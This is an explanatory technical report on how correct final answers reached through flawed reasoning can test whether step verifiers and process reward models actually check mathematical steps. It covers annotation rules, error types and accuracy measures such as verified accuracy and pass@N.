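# Correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning as a test of step verifiers

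## What step verifiers do, and why right answers with wrong steps test them

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its steps before giving an answer. A *step verifier* is a model that judges these individual steps, not only the final answer. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to supply rewards in training, and to check work that has no short answer to check against, such as a proof. Before relying on a step verifier, a developer needs to find out whether its verdicts depend on the steps. In most solutions, the steps and the answer are either both right or both wrong, so a verifier that judges by the answer alone will seem reliable on most of them.

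The exceptions are solutions in which a wrong step still leads to the right answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a solution a *flawed positive* if its final answer matches the reference answer but at least one step is logically invalid. A step that lacks a necessary justification also counts, though people disagree about how much justification a solution needs. A *sound solution* has the right answer and no such step.

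A small invented case shows how this happens. The problem is to find |x| if 3x − 4 = 11, and a model writes four steps, numbered from 0:

- Step 0: We need to solve 3x − 4 = 11 for x and then take the absolute value.
- Step 1: Adding 4 to both sides gives 3x = −15.
- Step 2: Dividing by 3 gives x = −5.
- Step 3: Therefore |x| = 5.

Step 1 should read 3x = 15, so x is 5. The model gets −5, but its final answer is still right because taking the absolute value removes the sign. Step 1 is the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong or unjustified.

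### Checking the answer

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most mathematics benchmarks grade solutions by rule, using a program that compares only the final answer with a reference answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The program extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it into a standard form and compares the resulting string with the reference. If the strings differ, it calls a library function that tests whether the two expressions are equivalent. In the example, the program extracts 5, matches it to the 5 in the reference and returns "true" without checking the line 3x = −15.

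Even checking only the final answer goes wrong fairly often. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the checker. For one popular library in its default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections; a full stop after the answer could be enough. Another checker accepted 10,001 where the reference was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Better software can fix these mistakes about the answer, but even a perfect answer checker would still accept the solution above.

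In reinforcement learning, the same check becomes an *outcome reward*. The model being trained, called the *policy*, generates sample solutions, called *rollouts*. Under the usual rule, as Ding and colleagues write it, a rollout receives 1 if its answer matches the reference and −1 if it does not. The solution with the sign error therefore receives 1, the same as a sound solution.

Outcome rewards are appealing because nobody has to read the model's reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit these rewards with bringing language models to the top of competitions such as AIME, which grade mainly on final answers. But they argue that outcome rewards are not enough, because a model can reach a correct answer through bad logic or a lucky mistake, and because a proof has no final answer to compare. They report that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs,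 and often declare invalid proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious.

### Checking the steps

The first verifiers in this line of work also learned to judge solutions by their final answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. Researchers now call this design an outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM. Cobbe and colleagues noted in passing that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and so be wrongly labelled correct.

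A *process reward model* (PRM) gives each step a score, usually read as the probability that the step is correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both a PRM and an outcome reward model (ORM). Both models made a prediction after every step, and only their training labels differed. The ORM's label for every step depends on whether the final answer is correct, while the PRM's label depends on whether the steps so far are correct. In the example, the ORM's labels would be "correct" for all of steps 0 to 3, while the PRM's would be "correct" for step 0 and "incorrect" for steps 1 to 3.

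To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are taken at face value. Using the lowest score worked about as well. Suppose a PRM gave the four steps of the example 0.99, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90. The product is about 0.03 and the minimum is 0.05, so one low score is enough to fail the solution under either method, but it catches the error only if it falls on the faulty step.

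A *critic model* is a general language model, prompted or trained to do the same job by reading a solution and writing out where it goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions in which experts marked the first error, gives critics a simple prompt to review a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. For the example, the correct reply is 1. A critic usually also writes an explanation that a person can check, whereas a PRM returns only numbers.

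Both the prompt and the benchmark stop at the first error, as did the people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues. After that, correctness becomes ambiguous. Step 2 of the example correctly divides −15 by 3 to get −5, but the −15 is wrong. One annotator could reasonably call the step correct and another incorrect.

Step labels cost much more than answer labels, and developers get them from people, from sampling or from another model. Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions, and released about 800,000 of the resulting labels as the PRM800K dataset. *Monte Carlo labels* need no human readers. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label still depends on final answers, because it is set by how many continuations reach the right one. Developers can also have a strong language model judge each step, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025)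 did for 860,000 solutions in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

### Four combinations of answer and steps

An answer can be right or wrong, and the steps can be sound or flawed. The table lists the four combinations for the example problem, with the correct verdict on each and the verdict a verifier would give if its output depended only on the answer.

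| Final answer | Steps | Example | Deserved verdict | Verdict from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 3x = 15, x = 5, answer 5 | Accept | Accept |
| Right | Flawed | 3x = −15, x = −5, answer 5 | Reject | Accept |
| Wrong | Flawed | 3x = 7, x = 7/3, answer 7/3 | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong | Sound | Hardly ever occurs | – | Reject |

The last two columns differ in the second row. An answer-only verifier gives the right overall verdict on every sound solution and every wrong answer without checking the steps, so only flawed positives (right answers with wrong steps) can show that it ignores them.

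How much this matters depends on how many flawed positives a test set contains. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 3,400 solutions are flawed positives, so a verifier that accepted every solution with a correct final answer and rejected the rest would give the correct verdict on about 85% of them. On the benchmark's grade-school problems, where 7 of 400 solutions are flawed positives, it would be correct on 98%. Such a verifier would get full marks on a test that checks only the final answer of the solution it selects, which is how Lightman and colleagues scored their verifiers.

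Asking a verifier to locate the error makes it harder to rely on the final answer alone. A wrong answer shows that a mistake exists but not where it is, so the verifier has to find it in the steps. Knowing that there is a mistake still helps, because the verifier only has to pick the most suspicious step. In a flawed positive, the final answer gives no sign of a mistake. The verifier has to reject step 1 of the example even though the final answer is right.

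The fourth row is nearly empty because a solution must reach the right answer if every step, including the last, follows from the problem. A case can arise only from some other mistake, such as a wrong reference answer or an error the annotators missed. Zheng and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of their annotated solutions fell into this row, most of them on Olympiad-level problems, and discarded them.

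A wrong final answer almost guarantees a mistake somewhere in the working, but a right one is much weaker evidence that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer. Solutions that reach a right answer through flawed steps are harder to find, because a person or a model has to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues said they measured reasoning errors only among solutions with right answers because a simple filter can remove wrong answers but leaves these errors behind.

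Behavior close to that in the last column of the table has appeared in training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tried to train a step-level model from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. A preliminary version used the highest error score among the steps as the score for the whole solution. The model soon collapsed into an ORM, making meaningful predictions only at the end of the solution and giving every earlier step the same trivial value. Their final method avoids the collapse, but they concede that their principle does not strictly hold for right answers reached by flawed reasoning, because the training label then marks every step as sound.

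Released PRMs show a milder symptom. Zhang and colleagues looked at which step received the lowest score, since that score counts most against a solution. For four of the models they examined, the last step, which normally holds the answer, scored lowest in more than 40% of responses. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the last step can contain a real mistake.

Uesato and colleagues, however, found that the predictions of their ORMs, which were trained only on answer labels, agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the answer labels. They called this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems. Whether a verifier was trained on answers or on steps is therefore a poor guide to which of the two it tracks, and flawed positives offer a direct test.

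Lightman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that automatic grading mislabels solutions that reach the correct answer with incorrect reasoning, and they had some evidence that this makes reward models worse. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with two kinds of solution-level label, one from checking the final answer and the other from their large PRM, which marked a solution correct only if every step passed. The PRM's labels produced noticeably better reward models, even though the researchers scored all the models by the final answers of the solutions each model selected. They attributed the gap to better labels for solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, while cautioning that such solutions are arguably overrepresented in MATH, the dataset of competition problems they used.

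### The trouble with "false positive"

Papers in this literature often use the term "false positive", but they mean different things by it. Wang and colleagues, like Cobbe and colleagues before them, use it for a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues use it for a verifier's mistake of passing an invalid proof. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use it for a single wrong step that receives a high score, and Xin uses it for a wrong answer that an answer checker accepts.

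Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" in two ways in the same paper. In the main text, it means a right answer reached through incorrect reasoning. In the appendix, it means a solution that their PRM wrongly approved. One appendix example is a problem about two people who exchange coloured balls between bags. The solution counts 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10 and gets a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3. The PRM missed the error, but the final answer is wrong, so the solution is a false positive only in the second sense.

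The confusion matters most in reported rates. Wang and colleagues divide the number of flawed positives by the number of solutions with right answers, which describes the model that wrote the solutions. Agrawal and colleagues report the share of wrong steps that a PRM accepts, which describes the model that judged them. A "false positive rate" of 30% could mean either. Jia and colleagues label steps that contain an error "positive", so for them a false positive would be a sound step that the verifier flags.

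To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses *flawed positive* for a solution that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. A *missed error* is a flawed step or solution that the verifier accepts, whatever the final answer, and a *false alarm* is a sound step or solution that it flags. If a verifier accepts the example, that is a missed error on a flawed positive. If it passes step 1 and rejects the solution because of step 2, its verdict is right, but it has missed the first error, which is in step 1.

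## Deciding which errors make a correct solution flawed

The sign error in the |x| example is easy to judge, because the line 3x = −15 is false. Many steps are harder to judge, such as when a solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero, claims a pattern for every n after trying three values, or makes a slip and corrects it two lines later. Annotators need a rule for such cases, and research groups have written different ones, so the same solution can count as sound in one dataset and as a flawed positive in another. The choice also affects a verifier's score, because under a strict rule the verifier will seem to miss errors that a lenient annotator would not have marked.

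### The rules annotators follow

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to treat a step as wrong if it contained any of four kinds of error:

- Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, algebra or formulas.
- Logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions.
- Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of the problem or of a mathematical idea.
- Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the validity of the solution.

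The list was open-ended, and annotators could also rely on their own expertise. They did not have to record the type of each error they found, because Zheng and colleagues thought classifying errors by type was impractical.

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the 3,400 solutions: 400 for grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each for harder problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half the solutions in each set had correct final answers. Some models wrote many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, so a label such as "the error is in step 3" would have been hard to compare across solutions. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model redivide the text into steps of similar size, and dropped any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

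The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed a qualifying test, but they hesitated over Olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three had named the same step or three had found no error. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three of the five annotators agreed, and they discarded about 30% in all. The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three annotators all agreed.

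| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the task itself. Three people agree on an error only if they all pick the same step, but they agree that a solution is sound if none of them finds an error. The middle column is also weak evidence about flawed positives in particular, because 1,700 of its 2,221 solutions have wrong final answers. Both columns exclude the discarded solutions, where agreement was worst, although a verifier in use will be given disputed solutions like these. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, especially on Olympiad problems, and that discarding solutions may have removed particularly hard problems.

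Wang and colleagues used a similar list: calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and jumps in reasoning, where a solution omits essential steps. But they let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. That exemption is awkward to apply because no error in a flawed positive has changed the final answer, so the label depends on which errors the annotator considers minor.

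Examples from Wang and colleagues show how hard it is to decide whether an error makes a solution flawed. One problem asks for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gives the sum as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847, and correctly answers 3. Wang and colleagues present this as a calculation error that makes the solution flawed, although another annotator could reasonably have excused it as a minor slip. Another problem asks for the last digit of a tower of powers made of twenty-four 24s. The model misreads the definition and writes a tower of only a few 24s, but still gets the right answer because the last digit is 6 for any such tower with at least two 24s.

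Under the definition that Ding and colleagues use, a single logically invalid step makes a solution flawed, however little depends on it. This avoids having to decide which errors are minor, but someone must still decide which steps are invalid. When they tested language models as judges, using solutions and labels from ProcessBench, many of the models flagged far too much, often objecting to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions that the human annotators had let pass. Even a strict definition therefore needs a lower limit on what counts as invalid, and in practice the person or model applying the definition sets that limit.

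### Six types of error behind right answers

Lists like these sort errors by what went wrong in the step. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead asked how a wrong derivation could still end in the right answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with outcome rewards and collected four of its responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model, drafted a list of recurring patterns. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then checked the responses and assigned each flawed positive to a pattern or to "other". The researchers revised the list to cover what it had missed, which left them with six types.

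| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralising from cases | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for all n | 21 |
| Error irrelevant to the answer | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Unchecked precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0; the solution is x = 2, so no harm follows | 34 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest area does occur in that case | 18 |
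| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Unexplained jump ("miracle step") | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |

The counts add up to 131, but there may be fewer flawed solutions than that, because one solution can contain several types of error. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the right pair, without explaining where the pair came from. It checked the pair only at n = 1. Then, while arguing that no other pair works, it computed f(f(n)) as n², when the result is n. Mang and colleagues counted an unexplained jump, an overgeneralisation and an irrelevant error in this solution.

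A flawed solution can reach the correct answer by coincidence. Ding and colleagues describe a competition problem in which Alice picks a set of positive integers and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in Alice's set. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers. The model used a wrong formula for the number of sets, could not get a total of 2,024, and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which add up to 55. Alice's set is actually {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which also adds up to 55.

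Another of their cases fits the pattern of an unexplained jump. The model had to find a number k, but an algebra slip led it to k³ − 6k² + 24k − 35 = 0. It tried k = 5, got 60 instead of 0, noted that this was wrong, and then gave 5 as its final answer. The correct equation has 12k in place of 24k, and 5 does solve it. However, nothing in the written solution supports this answer, and its last check counts against 5.

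Three of the six error types (overgeneralisations, unchecked preconditions and unverified assumptions) often involve a true claim that the solution fails to justify. Together they make up 73 of the 131 counts, or 56%, so more than half of what Mang and colleagues found depends on how much justification an annotator demands. This is especially so for unchecked preconditions, the largest group, since some teachers would deduct a mark for dividing by x without saying that x is nonzero, while others would not notice the omission.

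### Whether unexplained jumps come from memory

When a solution jumps to the right answer, the model may have been able to produce that answer without working through the problem. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working. They collected its 64 leading candidates for each problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs as the text grows, and looked for the right answer among them. It was there for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems whose solutions contained miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems whose solutions had the other types of flaw.

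Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a significant part of the explanation. On their account, the model's training data contained these questions with their answers, and the model can recall the answer but not a derivation. When its working fails, it gives the recalled answer. They argue against three other explanations.

One possibility is that the problems are easy enough to solve without written reasoning. Mang and colleagues reply that the model gets fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems right on a single try, even with reasoning. But that figure is an average over whole benchmarks. A flawed positive can occur only on a problem the model answered correctly, and those problems are probably easier for it than the rest.

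Blind guessing is a weaker explanation. Answers on AIME, one of the four benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The lowest rate on any benchmark was 33%. OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions, which are even harder to guess.

The model could also be making an educated guess from the numbers in the question. Mang and colleagues note that the candidates cover wide ranges that differ from problem to problem, which they read as a sign of knowledge about the problem. They add that recall was comparable on OlympiadBench and AIME, even though educated guessing should work much worse on OlympiadBench.

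However, this explanation is still plausible given the candidates they print. For the AIME question whose answer is 468, 12 of the 13 printed candidates are multiples of 13, the radius of a circle given in that problem. For the question whose answer is 809, several candidates are simple fractions of 2024, the upper limit given in the problem: 1012 is half of it, 506 a quarter and 1518 three quarters. It is not obvious why a model that had stored the answer would produce these numbers. They look more like the results of a rough calculation the model does without writing it down, although it could be doing this on some problems and recalling answers on others.

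The difference between 83% and 63% is also less certain than it looks. If the percentages were calculated from the 21 miracle steps in the table, they differ by only about four cases. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as correlational. Problems written after the model's training data was collected would test that link better, because the model could not have memorised their answers.

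An annotator does not have to decide whether the model remembered 5 or estimated it. In either case the written steps do not lead to 5, and a step verifier should flag them. The probe does show that the model often has the right answer available before it writes any steps, so a right answer is weak evidence that the steps produced it.

### Repairs, gaps and side remarks

Rules disagree mostly over errors that the solution later corrects, steps that it skips, and false remarks on which nothing depends. The most explicit rules for these cases come from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. The paper mainly studied how a verifier's verdicts change when it is given the reference answer, which required labelling the first error in every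 solution.

They defined the first error as the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. The step counts even if the solution later corrects it or the false claim is a side remark that doesn't affect the result. A missing derivation does not count, and a plausible claim without support does not count unless it is false. A solution may try an approach and abandon it, but a false statement made along the way is still an error.

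In a pilot, six annotators applied an early version of this scheme to 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. The annotators also recorded a type for each error, but three quarters of their choices fell into two categories, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped error types from the form. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' decision not to ask for types and suggests that an annotation form should offer only a few clearly different options.

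The final labels included 24 flawed positives. Yeadon and colleagues then coded each one by how the error related to the answer.

- **Exploratory or repaired: 8.** In a problem about quantum channels, the model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one. Several steps later it calculated the rank properly, got a different value, and used that in the rest of the derivation.
- **Supplementary claims: 7.** The model misdescribed the wavelength of a wave passing through a slab of material, but the question asked only for the wave's amplitude.
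- **Harmless to the result: 7.** A wrong factor, which could only be 1 or −1, entered both halves of a calculation. The two copies multiplied to 1 and disappeared.
- **Substantive: 2.** In these solutions, the argument given for the answer did not support it.

One of the two substantive cases asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. In the other case, the model had to count how many values of a quantity lie below 14. It argued that the non-zero values come in identical pairs, which is false. The two values it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

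This result does not establish that right answers rarely rest on bad arguments. The sample is small, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. The definition also lowers the substantive count. A solution that states the right answer without deriving it makes no false claim, so it never enters the 24, whereas Mang and colleagues would count it as a miracle step. The solutions also came from three of the strongest models of early 2026, while Mang and colleagues studied a model with 4 billion parameters.

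The table shows how five groups treat the three difficult kinds of step, going by their written definitions and instructions.

| Source | Error later repaired | Skipped step | False side remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | No stated rule | Counts if the solution needs it to be valid | Counts |
| Wang and colleagues | No stated rule | Counts if essential | Annotators may ignore it if minor |
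| Ding and colleagues | Counts, if the definition is taken literally | Counts as a flawed pattern | Counts if logically invalid |
| Mang and colleagues | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Counts | Does not count unless a false claim follows | Counts |

Mang and colleagues disagree with Yeadon and colleagues about whether repaired errors and skipped steps make a correct solution flawed. Mang and colleagues told their judge model to treat a passage such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" as part of thinking, not as an error, which is sensible for models that reason at length and often correct themselves. Yeadon and colleagues wanted a label that two readers could reach without debating an error's consequences, and the earliest false statement is easier to identify than the most important one.

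Skipped steps are also hard to judge, because models differ in how much of their working they write down. When Mang and colleagues tested leading models, o4-mini gave such terse solutions that annotators struggled to tell whether the reasoning was valid, and the researchers suspected that this had raised its count of flawed positives. If annotators count every gap as an error, they measure how fully a model writes as well as how well it reasons. But if they ignore gaps, they could accept a solution that skips all the calculations, since none of its steps has to be false. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model answered an AIME problem with seven headed steps describing what it would calculate, then gave the right answer, 245, without calculating anything.

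False side remarks matter less, but counting them as flaws can give very different solutions the same label. Mang and colleagues compare two solutions to a problem in which a point goes through the same three-part transformation six times, ending at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. One model counted each part as a whole transformation, so it undid the transformation twice instead of six times. Its answer was right only because applying the transformation twice returns any point to where it started. Another model proved that fact, concluded that the point must have started where it ended, and then wrote one wrong coordinate while checking its answer. Mang and colleagues count both solutions as flawed, although a developer testing whether a model can reason would want to distinguish them.

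### Whether one error condemns everything after it

Whether a later step can repair an error depends on what a step label describes. Jia and colleagues label the solution so far, from the problem up to a given step, and mark it as erroneous if it contains any error. Once a solution contains an error, every longer version of it does too, so the label can never change back. Their main analysis covers only reasoning without self-correction, though they say that a simple transformation extends the method to solutions that backtrack.

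Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that rules built around the first error ignore recovery. Current reasoning models do find and correct their own mistakes, so an early error need not spoil the argument that the model ends up with. Their PRM therefore asks whether the reasoning currently in force contains an unresolved error. For each step it estimates two probabilities. The *break* probability, b, is the chance that the step makes valid reasoning invalid, and the *repair* probability, r, is the chance that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

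v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r.

The first term covers reasoning that was valid and stayed so, and the second covers reasoning that was invalid and has now been repaired.

Suppose the model in the |x| example had written "3x = −15" and then added "Wait, 11 + 4 is 15, so 3x = 15". With invented numbers, suppose v is 0.98 before the sign error, the error has b = 0.90 and r = 0.05, and the correction has b = 0.02 and r = 0.85. Then v falls to about 0.10 after the error and rises to about 0.86 after the correction. Under the rule of Jia and colleagues, the solution would remain erroneous to the end. Their rule corresponds to fixing r at zero, which reduces the formula to multiplying 1 − b across all the steps, much as Lightman and colleagues multiplied their step scores.

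Checking a text for false statements is useful to someone who will read or reuse its individual steps, while checking whether the final argument holds is useful to someone deciding whether to accept the conclusion. If a developer trains a verifier for one check but tests it on labels made for the other, the test can count intended behavior as errors. For example, a verifier that ignores corrected slips would be marked as missing an error in each of the repaired physics solutions above, while one that flags them would be marked as raising a false alarm under the instruction Mang and colleagues gave their judge.

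Allowing for repair risks counting a lucky answer as a repaired one. In the original |x| example, the absolute value hides the sign error, but no step corrects it. Gan and colleagues train their PRM partly on final answers, treating a right answer as a sign that the reasoning ended in a valid state. On a flawed positive, that label pushes the PRM to lower its break probabilities or raise its repair probabilities even though the error remains. They know that a right answer does not prove every step valid, and they use a dataset that a language model has filtered to remove doubtful cases. How well this works depends on how many flawed positives the filter misses.

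### A rule that records severity and repair separately

A single label of "flawed" or "sound" forces annotators to settle all these questions at once, and nobody can undo their choice later. It is safer to record the facts separately and decide afterwards which combinations count. Under the following rule, which draws on the practices above and adds a test for severity, the annotator records four things for each error.

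1. **Location.** The number of the earliest step that is false or lacks a justification it needs, with one sentence saying what is wrong. A gap counts if a competent reader could not fill it with routine work from what is already on the page. Matters of style, such as an unsimplified fraction, do not count.
2. **Kind.** *False* if the step makes a claim that is untrue, and *unjustified* if the claim is true or plausible but the solution has not earned it.
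3. **Severity.** *Peripheral* if the argument for the answer still stands after deleting the step. *Local* if the argument needs the step, but correcting it or adding a routine check lets the same method reach the same answer. *Structural* if neither is enough and the solution needs a new argument.
4. **Repair.** The number of the later step that withdraws or replaces the claim, or "none". A repair counts only if the rest of the solution uses the corrected version. An error that cancels out, or that the question happens not to depend on, has not been repaired.

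The annotator judges severity as if the repair had not happened, so that one entry does not determine the other. Applied to cases from this section, the rule gives these records:

| Case | Kind | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = −15, when the question asks for an absolute value | False | Local | None |
| The same slip, followed by "Wait, 3x = 15" | False | Local | Next step |
| A wrong coordinate in a final check | False | Peripheral | None |
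| Division by x without ruling out zero | Unjustified | Local | None |
| A pair of functions declared the only solution after a check at n = 1 | Unjustified | Structural | None |
| A wrong count of Bob's sets, then a set that does not fit | False | Structural | None |

If the first error is peripheral or the solution repairs it, annotators should keep reading, because a worse error may follow and a label that records only the first would omit it. They should fill in the same four entries for each further error, stopping after the first unrepaired error in the main argument or at the end of the solution.

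Severity will be the least reliable entry. For this reason, Yeadon and colleagues avoided asking annotators which error mattered most, and their pilot shows that people struggle to agree even on which step contains the error. At least three people should annotate each solution, and the dataset should report their agreement on each entry separately for flawed positives and wrong answers. If they cannot agree, it is better to mark the solution as disputed than to discard it, so that developers can see how a verifier behaves on hard cases.

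With these records, a developer can count flawed positives strictly, including every unrepaired error, or narrowly, including only structural ones. Solutions whose only errors are repaired belong in a separate group, because developers may intend a verifier either to flag them or to accept them. The choice of which errors count can change the result. All 24 of the physics solutions count as flawed if any false step is enough, but only 2 do if the error has to undermine the argument.

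## Measuring how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning

Once researchers have settled which errors count, they can measure how often a model produces flawed positives. They sample solutions from the model, discard those with wrong final answers, have people or another model check the reasoning in the rest, and calculate what share of the checked solutions are flawed.

To find out how good the model is, they also need its answer accuracy, the share of problems it answers correctly. *Verified accuracy* is the share of problems it answers with a sound solution:

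verified accuracy = answer accuracy × (1 − flawed share of right answers)

Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, but reaches 30% of those correct answers through flawed reasoning. Out of 1,000 problems, it gets 600 right, 420 of them through sound reasoning, so its verified accuracy is 42%. The loss is 18 percentage points, or 30% of the original accuracy. Papers report the loss both ways, often with only a "%" sign, so it is safer to compare the two accuracies directly. In this example, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is 1 − 42/60 = 30%.

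The share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning also determines how much annotation a verifier test needs. If the share is 30%, annotators must read about 670 solutions with right answers to find 200 with flawed reasoning. If it is 3.5%, they must read about 5,700.

### Models from 2024

ProcessBench still has the largest set of human-checked counts broken down by difficulty. Its solutions come from open models released in 2024 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models.

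| Problem set | Right answers checked | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues found the same increase with difficulty for every model they plotted, and no model was much worse than the others. Harder problems need longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. A simpler reason to expect the increase is that models solve hard problems soundly less often, so flawed solutions can make up a larger share of their right answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by a flawed route 5% of the time on every problem. If it also solves an easy problem soundly 80% of the time, about 6% of its right answers to that problem come from flawed reasoning. If it solves a hard problem soundly only 10% of the time,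 the share is 33%.

These counts can't be used to calculate verified accuracy, because Zheng and colleagues chose the number of right answers in advance. The counts may also be too low, because three annotators had to name the same step for a flawed solution to stay in the dataset. If two annotators blamed step 3, two blamed step 5 and one found no error, Zheng and colleagues dropped the solution even though four of the five annotators thought it was flawed.

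Wang and colleagues measured verified accuracy directly and called it "manual accuracy". Their annotators read solutions from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models to 90 AIME problems and 100 problems each from MATH and Omni-MATH. The flawed share again rose with difficulty. But on AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had much higher flawed shares than the mathematics models, and even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's tendency to skip steps and to its logical errors.

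This doesn't necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that no model stood out. For the comparison between models, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each problem and annotated only the one that a reward model scored highest. That reward model came from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and its scoring could have affected the selection of solutions differently for the two families.

### Why drawing more samples does not remove the problem

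Wang and colleagues also tested four ways of sampling many solutions and choosing among them. Two generate complete solutions and choose one, either by reward score alone or by a vote on the answers weighted by those scores. The other two search step by step, using a PRM's scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. Answer accuracy and verified accuracy both generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them remained under all four methods.

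The gap was widest for *pass@N*, which counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right answer. Researchers often treat pass@N as an upper limit, the accuracy a model would reach if a perfect verifier always picked its best sample. If the reasoning has to be valid, the relevant limit is *verified pass@N*, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the N samples is a sound solution.

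Some algebra explains why pass@N is so easy to inflate. Suppose each sample has probability s of being sound and probability f of being a flawed positive, independently of the others. Then, for a single problem:

- pass@N = 1 − (1 − s − f)^N
- verified pass@N = 1 − (1 − s)^N

If a model can never solve a problem soundly, its verified pass@N on that problem stays at zero. But if it reaches the right answer by luck 2% of the time, its pass@64 is about 73% and its pass@256 is over 99%. With enough samples, pass@N counts nearly every problem whose answer the model can reach by luck. On problems the model can sometimes solve soundly, the two measures converge as N grows, so the lasting gap comes from problems it can answer but never solve soundly. Multiplying by one minus the flawed share works for single-sample accuracy, but it doesn't convert pass@N to verified pass@N, because a flawed sample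 doesn't lower the count if another sample for the same problem is sound.

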